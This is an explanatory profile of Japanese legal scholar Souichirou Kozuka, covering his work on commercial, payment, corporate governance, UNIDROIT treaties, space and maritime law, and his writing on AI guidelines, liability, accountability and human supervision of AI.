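# Souichirou Kozuka: career and work in commercial, maritime and AI law

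## Who is Souichirou Kozuka, and what is their main field?

Souichirou Kozuka (小塚荘一郎) is a Japanese legal scholar and professor in the Faculty of Law at Gakushuin University in Tokyo. Kozuka's main field is commercial law, which in Japan covers companies, business transactions, transport, insurance and payment. Readers outside that field may know Kozuka from debates about artificial intelligence. Kozuka wrote a general book on the subject, *AIの時代と法* ("Law in the Age of AI", 2019), and has chaired government study groups on new technology.

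Two short biographies of Souichirou Kozuka, written some years apart, both list commercial and corporate law first. The older one, from the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), also lists "maritime, air and space law" and mentions an interest in comparing legal systems. The later one, from the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, replaces maritime, air and space law with "law and technology", which suggests that Kozuka's focus has shifted.

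AI raises a problem that commercial lawyers have long worked on for shipowners and airlines. When someone suffers a loss that several businesses had a hand in, which of them should pay, and will insurance cover it? Takehiro Oya, a legal philosopher at Keio University, gives two examples in *AI and Law*. In one, a fully autonomous car causes an accident because it learned from incorrect data, and he asks who owes the victim damages and whether there is any point in punishing the car. In the other, an AI and a doctor both overlook the shadow of a cancer on an X-ray. Commercial lawyers also study how companies govern themselves, which is relevant because companies build and sell most AI.

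### Some legal terms

Japanese law faculties teach commercial law (*shōhō*) separately from general civil law. Civil law covers dealings between any two people, such as the sale of a used bicycle between neighbours. Commercial law covers matters where businesses need their own rules, such as how a company appoints its directors, what a carrier owes for damaged cargo, and when an insurer may refuse a claim.

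Under *fault liability*, a person pays for harm only if they caused it intentionally or negligently. A cyclist who hits a pedestrian while reading a phone is negligent and pays, but one whose well-maintained brakes snap without warning probably does not. *Strict liability* does not require intent or negligence. If a defective kettle scalds its owner, the manufacturer can owe compensation even if nobody can prove that anyone at the factory was careless. Much of the argument about AI accidents is about which rule should apply, because a victim may find it very hard to show which person made a mistake.

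*Soft law* means principles and guidelines that are meant to steer conduct but are not legally binding. Announcements on Japanese trains asking passengers to silence their phones work roughly this way, as most people comply even though there is no fine. A more significant example is Japan's Corporate Governance Code, a set of non-binding recommendations for listed companies. The Climate Governance Initiative, a network for company directors, nonetheless regards the Code as strong guidance on how directors should behave.

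Kozuka has worked on many treaties in *uniform private law*, especially those for ships and spacecraft. Uniform private law consists of rules for private dealings that several countries adopt in common, usually by treaty. For example, one article of the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, sets out which airline a traveller can claim against when a suitcase is lost between connecting flights run by different airlines. Kozuka wrote the commentary on that article for a Japanese handbook published in 2020.

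### Education and posts

Gakushuin University lists Kozuka's doctorate in law as dated February 2007, and the ECGI and OECD biographies both name the University of Tokyo as the awarding university. Kozuka had by then been an academic for more than a decade, starting in 1995 according to the Gakushuin profile. Japanese law faculties of the period often hired promising scholars years before they submitted their doctoral theses.

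Kozuka taught at Chiba University, near Tokyo, and at Sophia, a private university in Tokyo. The National Institute of Informatics' database of publicly funded research in Japan lists Kozuka as an associate professor at Sophia in 1998. Kozuka's affiliation changed from the law faculty to the graduate school of law in 2004, and Kozuka became a full professor in 2005. An entry for 2006 also lists Kozuka in Sophia's programme for training practising lawyers. Kozuka moved to Gakushuin as a professor in 2010 and has stayed there since.

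The OECD biography also lists teaching at Keio University and at the seminars that Ritsumeikan University and the Australian Network for Japanese Law hold in Tokyo every year. Luke Nottage, a scholar of Japanese law in Sydney, also became a regular co-author of Kozuka's. Gakushuin University counts 164 papers by Kozuka and another 131 items under books and other publications.

Anyone looking for these works needs two spellings. Japanese has long vowels that some people write out in the Roman alphabet and others drop, so the same given name appears as "Souichirou" and as "Soichiro". The National Institute of Informatics lists both. Kozuka's English articles of 2009 on insurance and consumer law carry the shorter form, while later ones mostly carry the longer. The University of Tokyo's English notice for Shishido, Ooya and colleagues' *AI to Shakai to Ho* (2020), a collection of round-table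 discussions on AI and society that Kozuka co-edited, also has "Soichiro". (The "Ooya" on its cover is the Takehiro Oya of the driverless car.)

### Payment, credit and franchising

Kozuka and Hatsuru Morita wrote a textbook on payment law, *Shiharai kessai hō*, whose second edition came out in 2014. According to its subtitle, the book covers payment methods from bills and cheques to electronic money. A traditional cheque ties the right to money to a piece of paper. Whoever properly holds the paper can collect, and a later holder who took it in good faith can usually do so despite disputes about the underlying sale. Electronic money has no paper to hand over, so the law needs another way to determine when a payment is final and who bears the loss when a stranger spends the balance.

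Kozuka came to digital finance early. The first project under Kozuka's name in the grants database dealt with legal issues of finance on the internet. Hideki Kanda of the University of Tokyo led the project, which ran from 1998 to 1999.

Much of Kozuka's work in the next decade was on bank lending. In a syndicated loan, several banks lend to one borrower on shared terms. Japanese companies had traditionally relied on a "main bank", a single lender with a close and lasting relationship to the firm. In 2007 Kozuka published an article comparing the newer syndicated loans with this older practice. Syndicated loans raise legal difficulties because the lenders have duties to one another and their interests can conflict. One may want to give a struggling borrower more time while another wants its money back at once. Kozuka wrote about this conflict in a 2009 article.

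In the same year, Kozuka and Naoe Fujisawa published "Old Ideas Die Hard?", on Japan's 2004 reform of secured transactions law, which lets a lender claim particular assets if the borrower defaults. They examined both the new rules and the reform's effect on banking practice. Kozuka's work on company boards focuses more strongly on whether reforms change how people behave.

Franchising is a smaller theme in Kozuka's work. In a franchise, a shop owner pays a chain to do business under its name, as many convenience-store owners do. Kozuka spoke about franchising in countries around the Pacific at the International Bar Association's conference in Singapore in October 2007.

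### Company boards

Grant funding suggests that Kozuka's main field is company law. The grants database lists 23 projects in which Kozuka took part. Kozuka led four of them, including three about how companies are run. The first, from 2012 to 2015, was about how the make-up of a board might improve corporate governance, meaning the way a company is directed and held to account. The second, from 2017 to 2020, was about what boards could contribute to a sustainable society. The third, from 2021 to 2024, widened the question from boards to contracts. The other project Kozuka led concerned AI and satellite data.

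The first project centred on independent directors, board members who come from outside the company's management and have no close business ties to it, so that in theory they can judge the executives without fear for their careers. In Honolulu in June 2012, Kozuka, Nottage and Manabu Matsunaka presented an empirical study of how Japanese companies appointed independent directors and what those directors then did. Its title included the question "In Action? Or Inactive?". Two months later, in Sydney, the three asked what kept Japanese boards from monitoring management. By February 2015, Kozuka, Matsunaka and Gen Goto were describing both a gradual reception of independent directors and a "persistent reluctance" towards them. The work contributed to *Independent Directors in Asia* (2016), a comparative volume that Kozuka produced with Nottage, Harald Baum and Daniel Puchniak for Cambridge University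 Press.

### Reform or fashion?

Kozuka's best-developed argument about Japanese companies concerns who reaches the board. *Diversity in Japanese Companies’ Boardroom* (2019) describes the post-war Japanese corporation as an "insiders' community" of employees who committed themselves to a single company for most of their working lives. A board seat in such a company tends to be the last promotion of a long career. A firm that picks its directors from people with decades of unbroken service will appoint hardly any women if few women have had careers of that kind, whatever its stated policy.

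In a 2018 talk, *Corporate governance as fashion?*, Kozuka recounted that Japan amended its Companies Act in 2014 and introduced the Corporate Governance Code the following year. Both dealt with the minimum number of outside or independent directors on a "comply or explain" basis, under which a company can either appoint the directors or publish its reasons for not doing so. Compliance was still very high, and Kozuka commented that governance reform had apparently come into fashion.

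The word "fashion" is important here. Companies might have complied because they had come to believe in outside supervision, or because everyone else was complying and a published excuse would have looked bad. A high compliance rate fits both explanations equally well, since it measures only who sits on the board.

The Code says that a board should balance diversity with a proper size. Kozuka found this curious, because the reform was meant to improve the performance of Japanese companies. The loose fit between the rule and that purpose suggests that other pressures influenced the reform. Kozuka examined one possible pressure, social norms, in a 2020 chapter for a Cambridge handbook, which used both norms and legal reform to explain why Japanese companies took up sustainability.

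A better test is what boards do once outsiders have joined. Lawyers distinguish executive boards, which make the main business decisions themselves, from monitoring boards, which leave those decisions to the managers and concentrate on choosing them, judging their results and, if necessary, removing them. Independent directors make most sense on a monitoring board. If the insiders' community were really breaking down, Japanese boards ought to be becoming monitoring boards.

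In *Introducing Sustainability into Japanese Corporate Governance* (2022), Kozuka asked whether Japan was really changing direction as its government promoted a "new capitalism", a slogan for an economy that would serve more than just shareholders. Japan had adapted quickly to demands for sustainability through non-mandatory codes, new statutory disclosure duties and better sustainable finance. Kozuka accepted that the focus of reform had shifted, but found that the approach was continuous with earlier reforms and that companies' acceptance of the monitoring model remained limited.

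The Code gives some support to this reading. Its June 2021 revision, as the Climate Governance Initiative summarises it, required boards to draw up a basic policy on sustainability in order to increase corporate value over the medium to long term. The subject was new, but the Code was still non-binding and the justification was still the company's value. A board of lifelong insiders can write a sustainability policy without changing its membership. Kozuka's article also examines companies' sustainability committees, which is useful because a committee can contribute to the board's work or exist only for show.

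Other observers put more weight on what has changed. The University of Sydney's *Japan* (2022), a post about a new book chapter on the same subject, describes a "gradual transformation" towards the interests of shareholders since the 1990s, when the asset bubble collapsed and foreign investors bought into the Japanese market, and includes in it a partial move to monitoring boards, mainly in listed companies. This view probably differs from Kozuka's in emphasis, since "partial" and "limited" can describe the same boards, and Kozuka's subtitle offers "a Continued Gradual Transformation" as the alternative to new capitalism. Kozuka's account has the advantage of explaining why compliance rose quickly while boards' practices changed slowly.

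Soft law of this kind can get companies to adopt a visible practice within a year or two, but outsiders can learn very little from it about whether the companies' decisions have changed. Japan soon relied on non-binding principles for AI as well, and Kozuka's 2017–20 project on boards also produced a 2021 article on how businesses put AI principles into practice through their corporate governance.

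## What has Kozuka done in maritime law, space law and UNIDROIT?

Kozuka's interest in lending extends to cases where a borrower stops paying and the collateral is an aircraft or a satellite, which may be under another country's jurisdiction or under none. No country can solve this problem alone, and much of Kozuka's work on it concerns treaties from UNIDROIT, the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law. Kanda (2024), in *UNIDROIT Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law*, describes UNIDROIT as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Rome, that studies how to modernise and harmonise private law, particularly commercial law. It began in 1926 as an auxiliary organ of the League of Nations. It drafts treaties, model laws and principles, which each state decides whether to adopt.

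### Correspondent of UNIDROIT

Kozuka is a UNIDROIT correspondent. The post dates from 1947, when the United States had not yet joined and the institute wanted news of American law. According to UNIDROIT (2022), correspondents now tell the secretariat about the law of their own country, advise it on transnational law, and act as informal ambassadors at home. They serve renewable three-year terms.

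UNIDROIT's Governing Council approves the organisation's plans and appoints its correspondents, who do not sit on the Council. Carla Sieburgh stopped being a correspondent for the Netherlands when she became an elected member of the Council for 2024 to 2028 (UNIDROIT, 2025).

The official list for June 2019 to May 2022 names Kozuka as one of two correspondents for Japan. The other, Hiroo Sono of Hokkaido University, has led a series of research projects on uniform private law in which Kozuka took part. The list covers renewals, so Kozuka already held the post before 2019. In 2022 the secretariat proposed reappointing both. Japan had three correspondents by May 2025, and the OECD biography, which cites a 2024 article, still gives Kozuka the title. It also lists Kozuka as an associate member of the International Academy of Comparative Law, a learned society.

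UNIDROIT's 2022 plan offered correspondents priority in translating its treaties. In 2021, Kozuka and a co-translator had already published a Japanese version of the protocol on mining, agricultural and construction equipment, one of four protocols to the Cape Town Convention.

### How the Cape Town Convention works

The Cape Town Convention of 2001 deals with security interests (lenders' claims on collateral) in valuable mobile equipment. The main treaty contains the general rules, and separate protocols adapt them to aircraft, rail vehicles, space assets, and mining, agricultural and construction equipment.

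Suppose an airline borrows $40 million from Bank A and offers a jet as collateral. In March Bank A registers its interest in the jet in an international online registry. In June the airline borrows another $20 million from Bank B against the same jet, and Bank B registers its interest too. The airline then defaults on both loans, and the jet sells for $50 million.

Bank A ranks first because it registered first. Leaving interest and costs aside, it recovers its full $40 million, and Bank B gets the remaining $10 million. The airline still owes Bank B another $10 million, but the jet no longer secures that debt.

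The date of registration matters more than the date of the loan. If Bank A had lent in March but registered only in July, Bank B would rank first, even if Bank B had known about the earlier loan. The rule sounds harsh, but it lets a lender find out where it would rank by searching one registry. Without it, the lender might have to research the laws of several countries to learn whether someone else had a better claim.

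If the borrower defaults, the Convention also lets the lender take possession of the jet, sell it or lease it out, provided the borrower has agreed to these remedies. This makes a loan less risky and therefore, in theory, cheaper. In 2019 Kozuka published an article on an attempt by the UNIDROIT Foundation to measure the economic effects of such treaties.

The Convention has to work alongside each country's own rules on collateral, courts and bankruptcy. Kozuka's 2017 volume, *Implementation of the Cape Town Convention and the Domestic Laws on Secured Transactions*, is about how the two interact. Kozuka was its "editor and main author", according to the ECGI biography. In 2022 Kozuka and Noriyuki Aoki published a related article that assessed Japan's reform of secured transactions law against the global standard.

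### Why satellites are harder

A bank cannot physically repossess a satellite in orbit as it could a jet at an airport, so it needs the satellite's operating codes to take control of it. The Space Protocol lets the parties agree to place the codes with a third person, who can release them after a default. Even then, the bank may need a government licence to operate the satellite, and export controls may stop it from passing technical data to a foreign buyer.

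A lender that switches off or moves a satellite carrying emergency communications could harm people who have nothing to do with the loan. The Protocol therefore allows governments to protect public services by making the lender wait before it acts. Much of a satellite's value lies in payments from its customers, so the Protocol also has rules on assigning the borrower's rights to that income to the lender.

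Kozuka started writing about these questions long before governments agreed on a text. A two-part article in 2003 covered the commercialisation of space and the legal basis for lending against assets there, and another in 2004 moved from aircraft finance to satellite finance. Kozuka's earlier work on the main Convention had mostly concerned aircraft. As negotiations on the Space Protocol neared their end, Kozuka (2011) examined the Convention and the draft Protocol together, compared them with Japanese law, and analysed the points still in dispute.

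These writings show Kozuka as a scholar explaining the Space Protocol to Japanese readers. The *Souichirou Kozuka* profiles from the OECD, ECGI and Inside GNSS do not mention any role in negotiating it, and neither does the introduction to the 2011 article.

The Protocol opened for signature in Berlin on 9 March 2012. According to M.J. Stanford's *The UNIDROIT Protocol to the Cape Town Convention* (2012), it can enter into force only after ten states have joined and an international registry for space assets is ready to operate. It had not met these conditions by 2025. UNIDROIT was still working on the subject that October, when it gave a presentation on the financing and transfer of small satellites at a space congress in Sydney (UNIDROIT, 2025).

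Kozuka returned to the differences between industries in a 2020 chapter on the Convention's "fitness" to its context, which considers the features of aircraft, rail and space financing. These differences matter because the Convention's rules depend on a lender being able to recover the equipment and find a buyer for it. Airlines around the world use the same models of jet, so a lender can usually find a new operator for a repossessed one. A train may fit only certain tracks, and passengers may depend on it every day. A satellite may have been built for one operator's network, and it wears out in orbit, where it can rarely be repaired. The Convention's record with aircraft is therefore weak evidence that it would make satellite loans cheaper.

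### Space law for business

Kozuka has also written about space law beyond finance. In 2015 Kozuka and Masahiko Sato edited *宇宙ビジネスのための宇宙法入門* ("Introduction to Space Law for Space Business"), published by Yuhikaku. The older space treaties mainly concern states, but a company that launches or operates satellites also needs to know about licences, contracts, insurance and its liability for accidents.

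One such question is who should pay if a company sent to remove a dead satellite damages a working one. In 2020, Kozuka and Makiko Shigeta presented a paper at a Japanese space conference on the civil liability of debris-removal companies. Kozuka has also compared liability for space accidents with liability for nuclear ones.

Kozuka helped lead the Space Law Committee of the International Bar Association, a worldwide organisation of lawyers, in 2016 and 2017. ECGI lists him as chair, but Inside GNSS, a satellite navigation magazine, lists him as co-chair.

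### Should countries harmonise their laws?

In January 2017, Kozuka surveyed the world's uniform law, covering 114 treaties and model laws. In *Idiosyncrasies of Japan and Asia towards the Harmonisation of Law*, he used the results to ask whether Japan has an unusual attitude to uniform law. At the time of the survey, Japan had not adopted the Cape Town Convention or its aircraft protocol.

Japan had adopted 24 of the 114, more than the world average of about 19 but fewer than the European average of about 31. France and the Netherlands led with 56 each. The Asian average was about 13, and no jurisdiction in Asia reached the European average. Japan had taken part in drafting uniform law since the early twentieth century, but it was slow to adopt the results. It joined the United Nations convention on international sales contracts in 2008, 28 years after the convention was adopted.

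Kozuka found that Latin American and Caribbean states had adopted about 18 instruments for harmonising law on average, five more than Asian jurisdictions. This contradicts a common theory that countries harmonise their laws to overcome the differences between them. Under that theory, Asia should be keener to harmonise because it has common law, civil law and socialist legal traditions, whereas most Latin American countries share Spanish or Portuguese roots and were influenced by the French Civil Code.

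Kozuka points to political history to explain the gap. Latin American states had held congresses on common legal rules since the nineteenth century, and Asia had no comparable movement. Trade does not explain the gap well. Asian economies built dense networks of trade and production without harmonising their private law, while Latin American countries tried earlier to integrate their economies but had limited success.

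Kozuka also thinks that the purpose of uniform law has changed. Uniform law was once an extension of the national codes, which lawyers saw as the foundation of a society. In many newer instruments, private law is a tool of economic policy, a view Kozuka calls "instrumentalist". For instance, a government that wants cheaper aircraft loans might adopt the Cape Town Convention for that reason alone. Kozuka traces this view to the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto, who argued that law is part of the institutional setting in which businesses operate.

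Kozuka had written about this change in a 2016 chapter, "The Bifurcated World of Uniform Law", whose subtitle contrasts the uniform law of "islands" with that of "the ocean". Lawyers sometimes picture a treaty as an island of common rules in a sea of national law. Kozuka later cited the chapter to support the point that the old link between uniform law and national codes no longer holds for recent instruments. If so, it makes little sense to judge every treaty by the same standard, because one may aim to give traders the same rule everywhere, while another may succeed if it helps a particular government reform its credit market.

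The survey also identified 13 instruments that Kozuka calls "must have" because a state with full foreign relations can hardly stay outside most of them. They include the New York Convention on enforcing foreign arbitration awards, which 158 jurisdictions had adopted. A government's choices among the other instruments may reveal its priorities. Ten Asian jurisdictions had adopted the Cape Town Convention and its aircraft protocol, and 15 had adopted a United Nations model law on electronic commerce, but Japan had adopted none of the three. Kozuka suggests that Japan, like continental Europe, is probably sceptical of using private law as a policy tool.

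This explanation is plausible, but the numbers are not enough to establish it. Japan also joined the sales convention very late, so its absence from the Cape Town system in 2017 could have been partly due to delay. Fourteen European jurisdictions had joined that system, so European scepticism looks uneven. The totals also give every instrument the same weight. A third of the 114 came from the Hague Conference, which works mainly on questions such as which country's law applies to a dispute. A country with little interest in those questions would have a low total even if it had joined many commercial treaties.

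### Ships and the Commercial Code

Ships are the most obvious omission from the Cape Town system, although lending against ships is older than lending against aircraft. In many countries, sailors with unpaid wages and salvors who rescued the ship can claim against it ahead of the lender without registering their claims. A lender who searches a register may therefore miss a claim that ranks above its own.

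The Comité Maritime International (CMI), an association of national maritime law associations, has studied how countries handle such loans. Kozuka summarized its work in a 2020 article on the comparative law of ship finance and ship security in Gakushuin's law journal, according to the publication list at the National Institute of Informatics.

Kozuka's other maritime writings concern Japan's code. In *Japan's Maritime Law Reform in an International and Regional Context* (2016), Kozuka explained that Japan's transport and maritime rules, which dated from the Commercial Code of 1899, were the oldest in Asia and had barely changed. China enacted a maritime law in 1993, Vietnam overhauled its own in 2005, and South Korea followed in 2008. Kozuka wrote that by then Japan could no longer put off reform.

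Kozuka's account shows that much of a Japanese law can take shape before the formal process begins. A private research group, made up mostly of academics but including some Ministry of Justice officials, started comparing foreign laws in 2011. A second private group, which added industry representatives and maritime lawyers, reported in November 2013. The ministry's Legislative Council, which advises on changes to basic laws, set up a committee in April 2014, and the second group's report largely determined what the committee discussed. The committee completed its proposal in January 2016. The resulting law is dated 25 May 2018 and took effect on 1 April 2019, according to *Partial Amendments to the Commercial Code and the Act on International Carriage*, a Waseda University note on the reform.

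Kozuka does not appear to have sat on the official committee. Neither of two member lists from Japan's Ministry of Justice includes Kozuka, and the name is also missing from its alphabetical place among the committee's secretaries. It is less clear whether Kozuka belonged to the private groups. Tomotaka Fujita convened the first, according to *商法（運送・海商関係）等の改正に関する中間試案*, the record of a Toyo University seminar on the draft reform. Kozuka's article describes that group's members only in general terms, without stating that Kozuka took part in its work.

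Four months after the law passed, maritime lawyers met for a colloquium in Toruń, Poland. Nawrot and Pepłowska-Dąbrowska (2020) collected the papers in *Codification of maritime law*, published by Routledge. In his chapter on Japan, Kozuka separates the elements that the country considered in codifying its maritime law from those it did not. The chapter is in the part on national codes, next to one on Spain.

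The distinction is important in Japan because the Commercial Code contains only some of its maritime law. Separate statutes cover the international carriage of goods by sea and liability for oil pollution. In 2019 the Diet, Japan's parliament, approved two more maritime conventions, one on pollution from ships' fuel and one on removing wrecks. Japan implemented both by amending the oil pollution statute.

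## How did Kozuka come to AI law, and what do their writings argue?

Kozuka's writings on AI and space law overlap. *Strict Liability and State Indemnification under Japanese Law* (2017) compares Japan's rules for rocket accidents with its rules for nuclear ones. A year later, Kozuka cited this comparison in an article on AI to explain why Japan had not made AI developers strictly liable.

### Rockets and reactors

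Fault liability is the general rule under Japan's Civil Code. Strict liability requires a special statute, and Japan has few of them. Kozuka lists statutes on mining, coal washing, nuclear power, and air and water pollution, plus a rule on car accidents that comes close to strict liability. In November 2016 the Diet passed another such statute, the Space Activities Act, which covers satellites and the rockets that launch them.

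Governments often introduce strict liability for dangerous but useful activities, such as nuclear power. According to Kozuka, the public accepts such activities more readily if victims can count on compensation.

If part of a rocket falls on a factory, the launch company owes compensation even if it was not at fault. The factory's owner cannot sue the firm that supplied a faulty valve, because the Act makes the launch company solely liable. The company must carry insurance, and the state can cover damage above the insured amount under an agreement with the company. If the rocket part hits a satellite in orbit instead, the company is liable only if it was at fault.

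Nuclear operators also bear strict liability, but the state promises them only "assistance" when their insurance runs out. Kozuka describes how this worked after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when estimates of the damage exceeded 8 trillion yen and only 120 billion was insured. The government set up a corporation to compensate victims and funded it with public money that it has to pay back out of levies, which Kozuka regards as a very long loan.

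Kozuka attributes the difference to international competition. The United States and France already backed their launch companies, and Japan wanted its own to compete with them. Japanese power companies dominate their local markets and have no foreign rivals.

### Satellite data, a book and a round table

In 2018 Kozuka gave a talk on a governance framework for AI at a conference of commercial law teachers. From 2019 to 2021 Kozuka led a publicly funded project on the legal problems of using AI in the satellite data industry. In 2020 Kozuka and Mayu Terada presented a paper on data law and commercial satellite imaging at the International Astronautical Congress, and the next year they gave two talks on how Japan and the EU promote the use of satellite data. The National Institute of Informatics lists the book *Law in the Age of AI* under the same grant as these papers.

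The round-table discussions behind *AI to Shakai to Ho* had started earlier, in the spring of 2018, and ran for two years in a legal magazine. Ichirō Satō, a professor at the National Institute of Informatics, explained the technology and found guest speakers from AI research and practice. George Shishido, who moderated, writes in the notice for the book that the discussions showed AI affecting every area of law, including criminal and labour law. Shishido adds that society must preserve values such as freedom and fairness as long as AI remains a "tool" of humans. This is one editor's summary of a conversation among many people, so it is weak evidence of what Kozuka thinks.

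### How digital technology changes law

Kozuka's own view is clearer from a talk in February 2020, three months after *Law in the Age of AI* came out. The slides, prepared for a working group of the government's regulatory reform council, describe three changes in what law has to deal with.

The first is a shift from goods to services. Product liability law covers a defective machine, but Japan has no such law for defective services, and it is hard to define a "defect" in a service. Kozuka gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI diagnostic device. The patient relies on the doctor as an expert, but the doctor may know little about AI.

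The second is a shift from property to information. Someone who buys a used smart device owns the device but does not automatically get the service history that made it useful. Kozuka doubts that "owning" data has a clear meaning. The law might reward the people who collect data or those who process it, but society also benefits when information circulates freely. Giving control to the person the data is about does not solve the problem, because families share televisions and cars. It leaves open who may forbid the manufacturer to pass the data on when family members disagree, and whether a car's data should reveal to the rest of the family where the father has been.

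The third is a shift from law to code. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig coined the phrase "code is law" to describe how software can restrict people as a statute would. Kozuka cites the technical limits on copying digital television programmes in Japan, which in practice overrode copyright law. Governments also use code deliberately, as when they encourage companies to build privacy protection into a product. Kozuka worries that a company's engineers then write rules that nobody voted for and that users may be unable to challenge in court. Kozuka therefore argues that updating old statutes for new devices will not be enough, and that lawyers need to ask again what law is for.

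### The draft guidelines of 2017

*Japan's Response to New Technologies* (2018) is about draft guidelines for AI research and development, which contain nine principles for developers. An expert conference under Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published the guidelines in July 2017. Kozuka has also sat on this conference.

| Principle | What developers should do |
|---|---|
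| Collaboration | Make systems that can connect and work with others |
| Transparency | Make it possible to check inputs and outputs and explain judgments |
| Controllability | Test systems in advance and consider human supervision or a way to shut them down |
| Safety | Avoid harm to life, body and property |
| Security | Protect systems against attacks and accidents |
| Privacy | Assess the risks to privacy in advance and guard against them |
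| Ethics | Respect human dignity and avoid unfair discrimination caused by training data |
| User assistance | Support users and give them suitable choices |
| Accountability | Inform users and others affected, and involve them |

The transparency principle also covers systems that keep learning after the developer finishes coding them. If such a system becomes harmful, the developer should have made it possible to find out how it learned to behave that way.

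Kozuka calls the guidelines *state-induced self-regulation*, meaning rules that an industry applies to itself because the government has prompted them. Japan uses this method in several ways. For example, a statute may let an industry write its own detailed rules, or companies may commit themselves to a particular reading of a statute. There was no statute on AI yet. The guidelines differ from the Asilomar principles, which researchers and industry leaders drew up in 2017 without a government behind them, and from the binding laws on robots that some members of the European Parliament wanted.

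Kozuka's explanation is that the Japanese government feared early legislation would stifle AI but still wanted the public to trust AI. Some European countries have used strict liability to win public trust in a new technology. The 2017 comparison showed that Japan has rarely done so, and Kozuka was therefore not surprised that the guidelines did not propose strict liability.

The guidelines do not address liability. A lawyer might argue that a developer was negligent if it skipped the recommended tests and its system then injured someone. Kozuka thinks the drafters left this point open because they did not want to influence the legal standard. The guidelines also call for safety, security and privacy to be protected "by design", but do not provide for enforcement if developers fail to do this.

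Kozuka suggests that the government may have drawn up the voluntary guidelines itself, rather than leaving them to industry, to give developers a "safe harbour". Kozuka cites as a clue that all nine principles address developers. Following the guidelines would not exempt a developer from liability, but it could help show that the developer had no bad motive. Developers who sell worldwide would want the same safe harbour everywhere, which fits with Japan's efforts to promote the guidelines abroad. Japan had already presented a draft to the G7 in April 2016, and Kozuka considers such initiative exceptional for a country that usually reacts to other countries' proposals.

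Kozuka offers the safe harbour only as a possibility. Like the state's support for rocket launches, it would reduce an industry's worries about liability. But the vague wording of the guidelines is a problem, because a company needs to know whether it qualifies, and it is hard to prove compliance with the principle that developers should "pay attention to the security of AI systems".

### Explaining a system and answering for its results

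Kozuka warns that the guidelines' heavy emphasis on explanation could imply that a developer only has to explain how a system works, after which the user takes on all the risk. Explanation and accountability are easy to confuse in Japanese, because the usual term for accountability, *setsumei sekinin*, literally means "responsibility to explain". Kozuka argues that accountability also includes answering for results, and that a provider may have to do so whether or not it gave an explanation.

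Suppose a company makes a delivery robot, and its manual warns that the robot sometimes fails to detect wheelchairs at dusk, explains why, and gives the error rate. A shop sends one out on a winter evening, and it knocks over a man in a wheelchair. He never saw the manual or agreed to take the risk. Although the company's explanation was thorough, it doesn't show that the robot was safe enough to sell. It may even help the man's case, because it proves that the company knew about the danger.

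The manual is still relevant because it gave the shop a clear warning. The shop could have kept the robot inside, so a court might make the shop bear some or all of the loss. But the court would first have to decide what the company and the shop should each have done to prevent the accident. An explanation is only one piece of evidence on that question, so I think Kozuka's distinction holds.

### Japan and Europe compared

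In 2019 Kozuka published an article in the *Uniform Law Review* that compared Japanese and European AI governance and considered whether countries need to harmonise their efforts. Kozuka's slides from February 2020 compare the two approaches point by point. Both start from general ideals and work down to principles and rules of conduct, and both put human dignity at the centre. Both concentrate on information and social principles and leave out contracts and liability.

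The European and Japanese documents leave out liability for different reasons. Europe planned to deal with it separately, while Japan showed little interest in liability rules. Europe's approach was to protect people's rights, and it recognised rights connected with democracy. Japan's was to pursue policy goals, and Kozuka found the link to democracy unclear in its documents. This is less favourable than Kozuka's 2018 judgment, which noted the draft guidelines' strong commitment to values such as freedom of expression.

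By 2021 Kozuka thought that AI principles around the world had nearly converged and that the next task was to put them into practice. Hatakeyama and Oiso are more doubtful in *AI 原則の国際的な潮流と日本のAI 原則の特質* (on international trends and the character of Japan's principles), where they find that Japanese principles differ from international ones even under similar headings, for example on emergencies and sustainability. Kozuka's own comparison gives them some support, since two documents can both use the label "human-centred" when only one starts from people's rights.

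### Who in a company is responsible?

In a May 2020 talk, Kozuka discussed "AI Hibari Misora", an AI recreation of a famous Japanese singer who died in 1989. Viewers disagreed about whether it was acceptable. In the slides, Kozuka asked who had the authority to make the decision and who was responsible for it, and suggested that if everyone talked until they all agreed, there may have been no governance at all.

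Kozuka developed this into *Implementation of AI principles by commercial entities* (2021), which argues that companies must treat AI principles as part of their corporate governance. Sony, NEC and Fujitsu had all adopted AI policies by 2019 and placed them under social responsibility or sustainability. Kozuka objects that companies tend to see social responsibility as something to pursue when business is good, and suggests cybersecurity as a better model. Cybersecurity costs money and earns none directly, but Japanese government guidance treats it as an essential investment and a duty of management.

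A company's own policy is not enough if other firms collect its data or build parts of its system. For now, Kozuka recommends that companies write AI principles into their contracts with suppliers, along with the right to inspect the supplier's work and end the contract after a breach. Such terms may conflict with Japanese rules that protect subcontractors, or with another country's law if the supplier is abroad.

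Insurance could also help, because an insurer covering AI risks could require a developer to follow AI principles, just as a fire insurer can require a building to have alarms. Kozuka sees a practical problem, because after an accident the insurer may need information from suppliers who have no contract with it and no wish to cooperate.

One reason for shareholders to pay for following the principles is that people will buy more AI products if they trust them, so the company gains in the long run. But Kozuka notes in slides from March 2021 that if the public trusts AI in general, a company that ignores the principles benefits from that trust without paying for it. The other reason is that careless AI harms outsiders, much as pollution does, and managers should limit that harm even when doing so does not raise profits.

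Kozuka does not want this second answer to give managers unchecked discretion. Managers who say they are balancing everyone's interests can easily end up serving their own, and AI governance could become an excuse to stall reform of Japanese boards.

The article then uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms to describe three ways society can influence the use of AI. Under "exit", customers stop buying bad products. Kozuka uses "loyalty" to mean that companies obey a regulator that bans such products. Under "voice", people tell companies what they object to, and the companies respond. Kozuka thinks voice is probably the most efficient approach where people disagree about how AI should be used. It depends on companies listening, though, and Kozuka's research on Japanese boards gives some reason to doubt that they will.

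### How much should a human decide?

In an ECGI blog post, *Corporate governance for the responsible use of AI*, Kozuka writes that an AI system's decisions are difficult to review. A full explanation might involve a huge number of parameters, and producing it would cancel out much of the benefit of using AI. Managers therefore have to decide how much explanation they need and how closely people should supervise the system.

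For the second decision, Kozuka turns to a framework from the Singapore government with three options:

- With a human *in the loop*, a person always makes the final decision.
- With a human *out of the loop*, the AI's decision replaces the human one.
- With a human *over the loop*, a person supervises the AI and can step in if something unexpected happens.

The choice depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do and how likely the AI is to make one. An online shop can let AI recommend books on its own, because a bad recommendation does little harm even if it happens often. A hospital would want a doctor to make the final cancer diagnosis, because even a rare mistake could be fatal. A warehouse might let robots move goods by themselves while an employee watches and can stop them.

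Probability is the harder of the two to judge. Kozuka notes that a system may keep learning after delivery, so the error rate a company measured before buying it may soon be out of date. Having a human in the loop does not guarantee a good decision either, as Oya's X-ray example shows.

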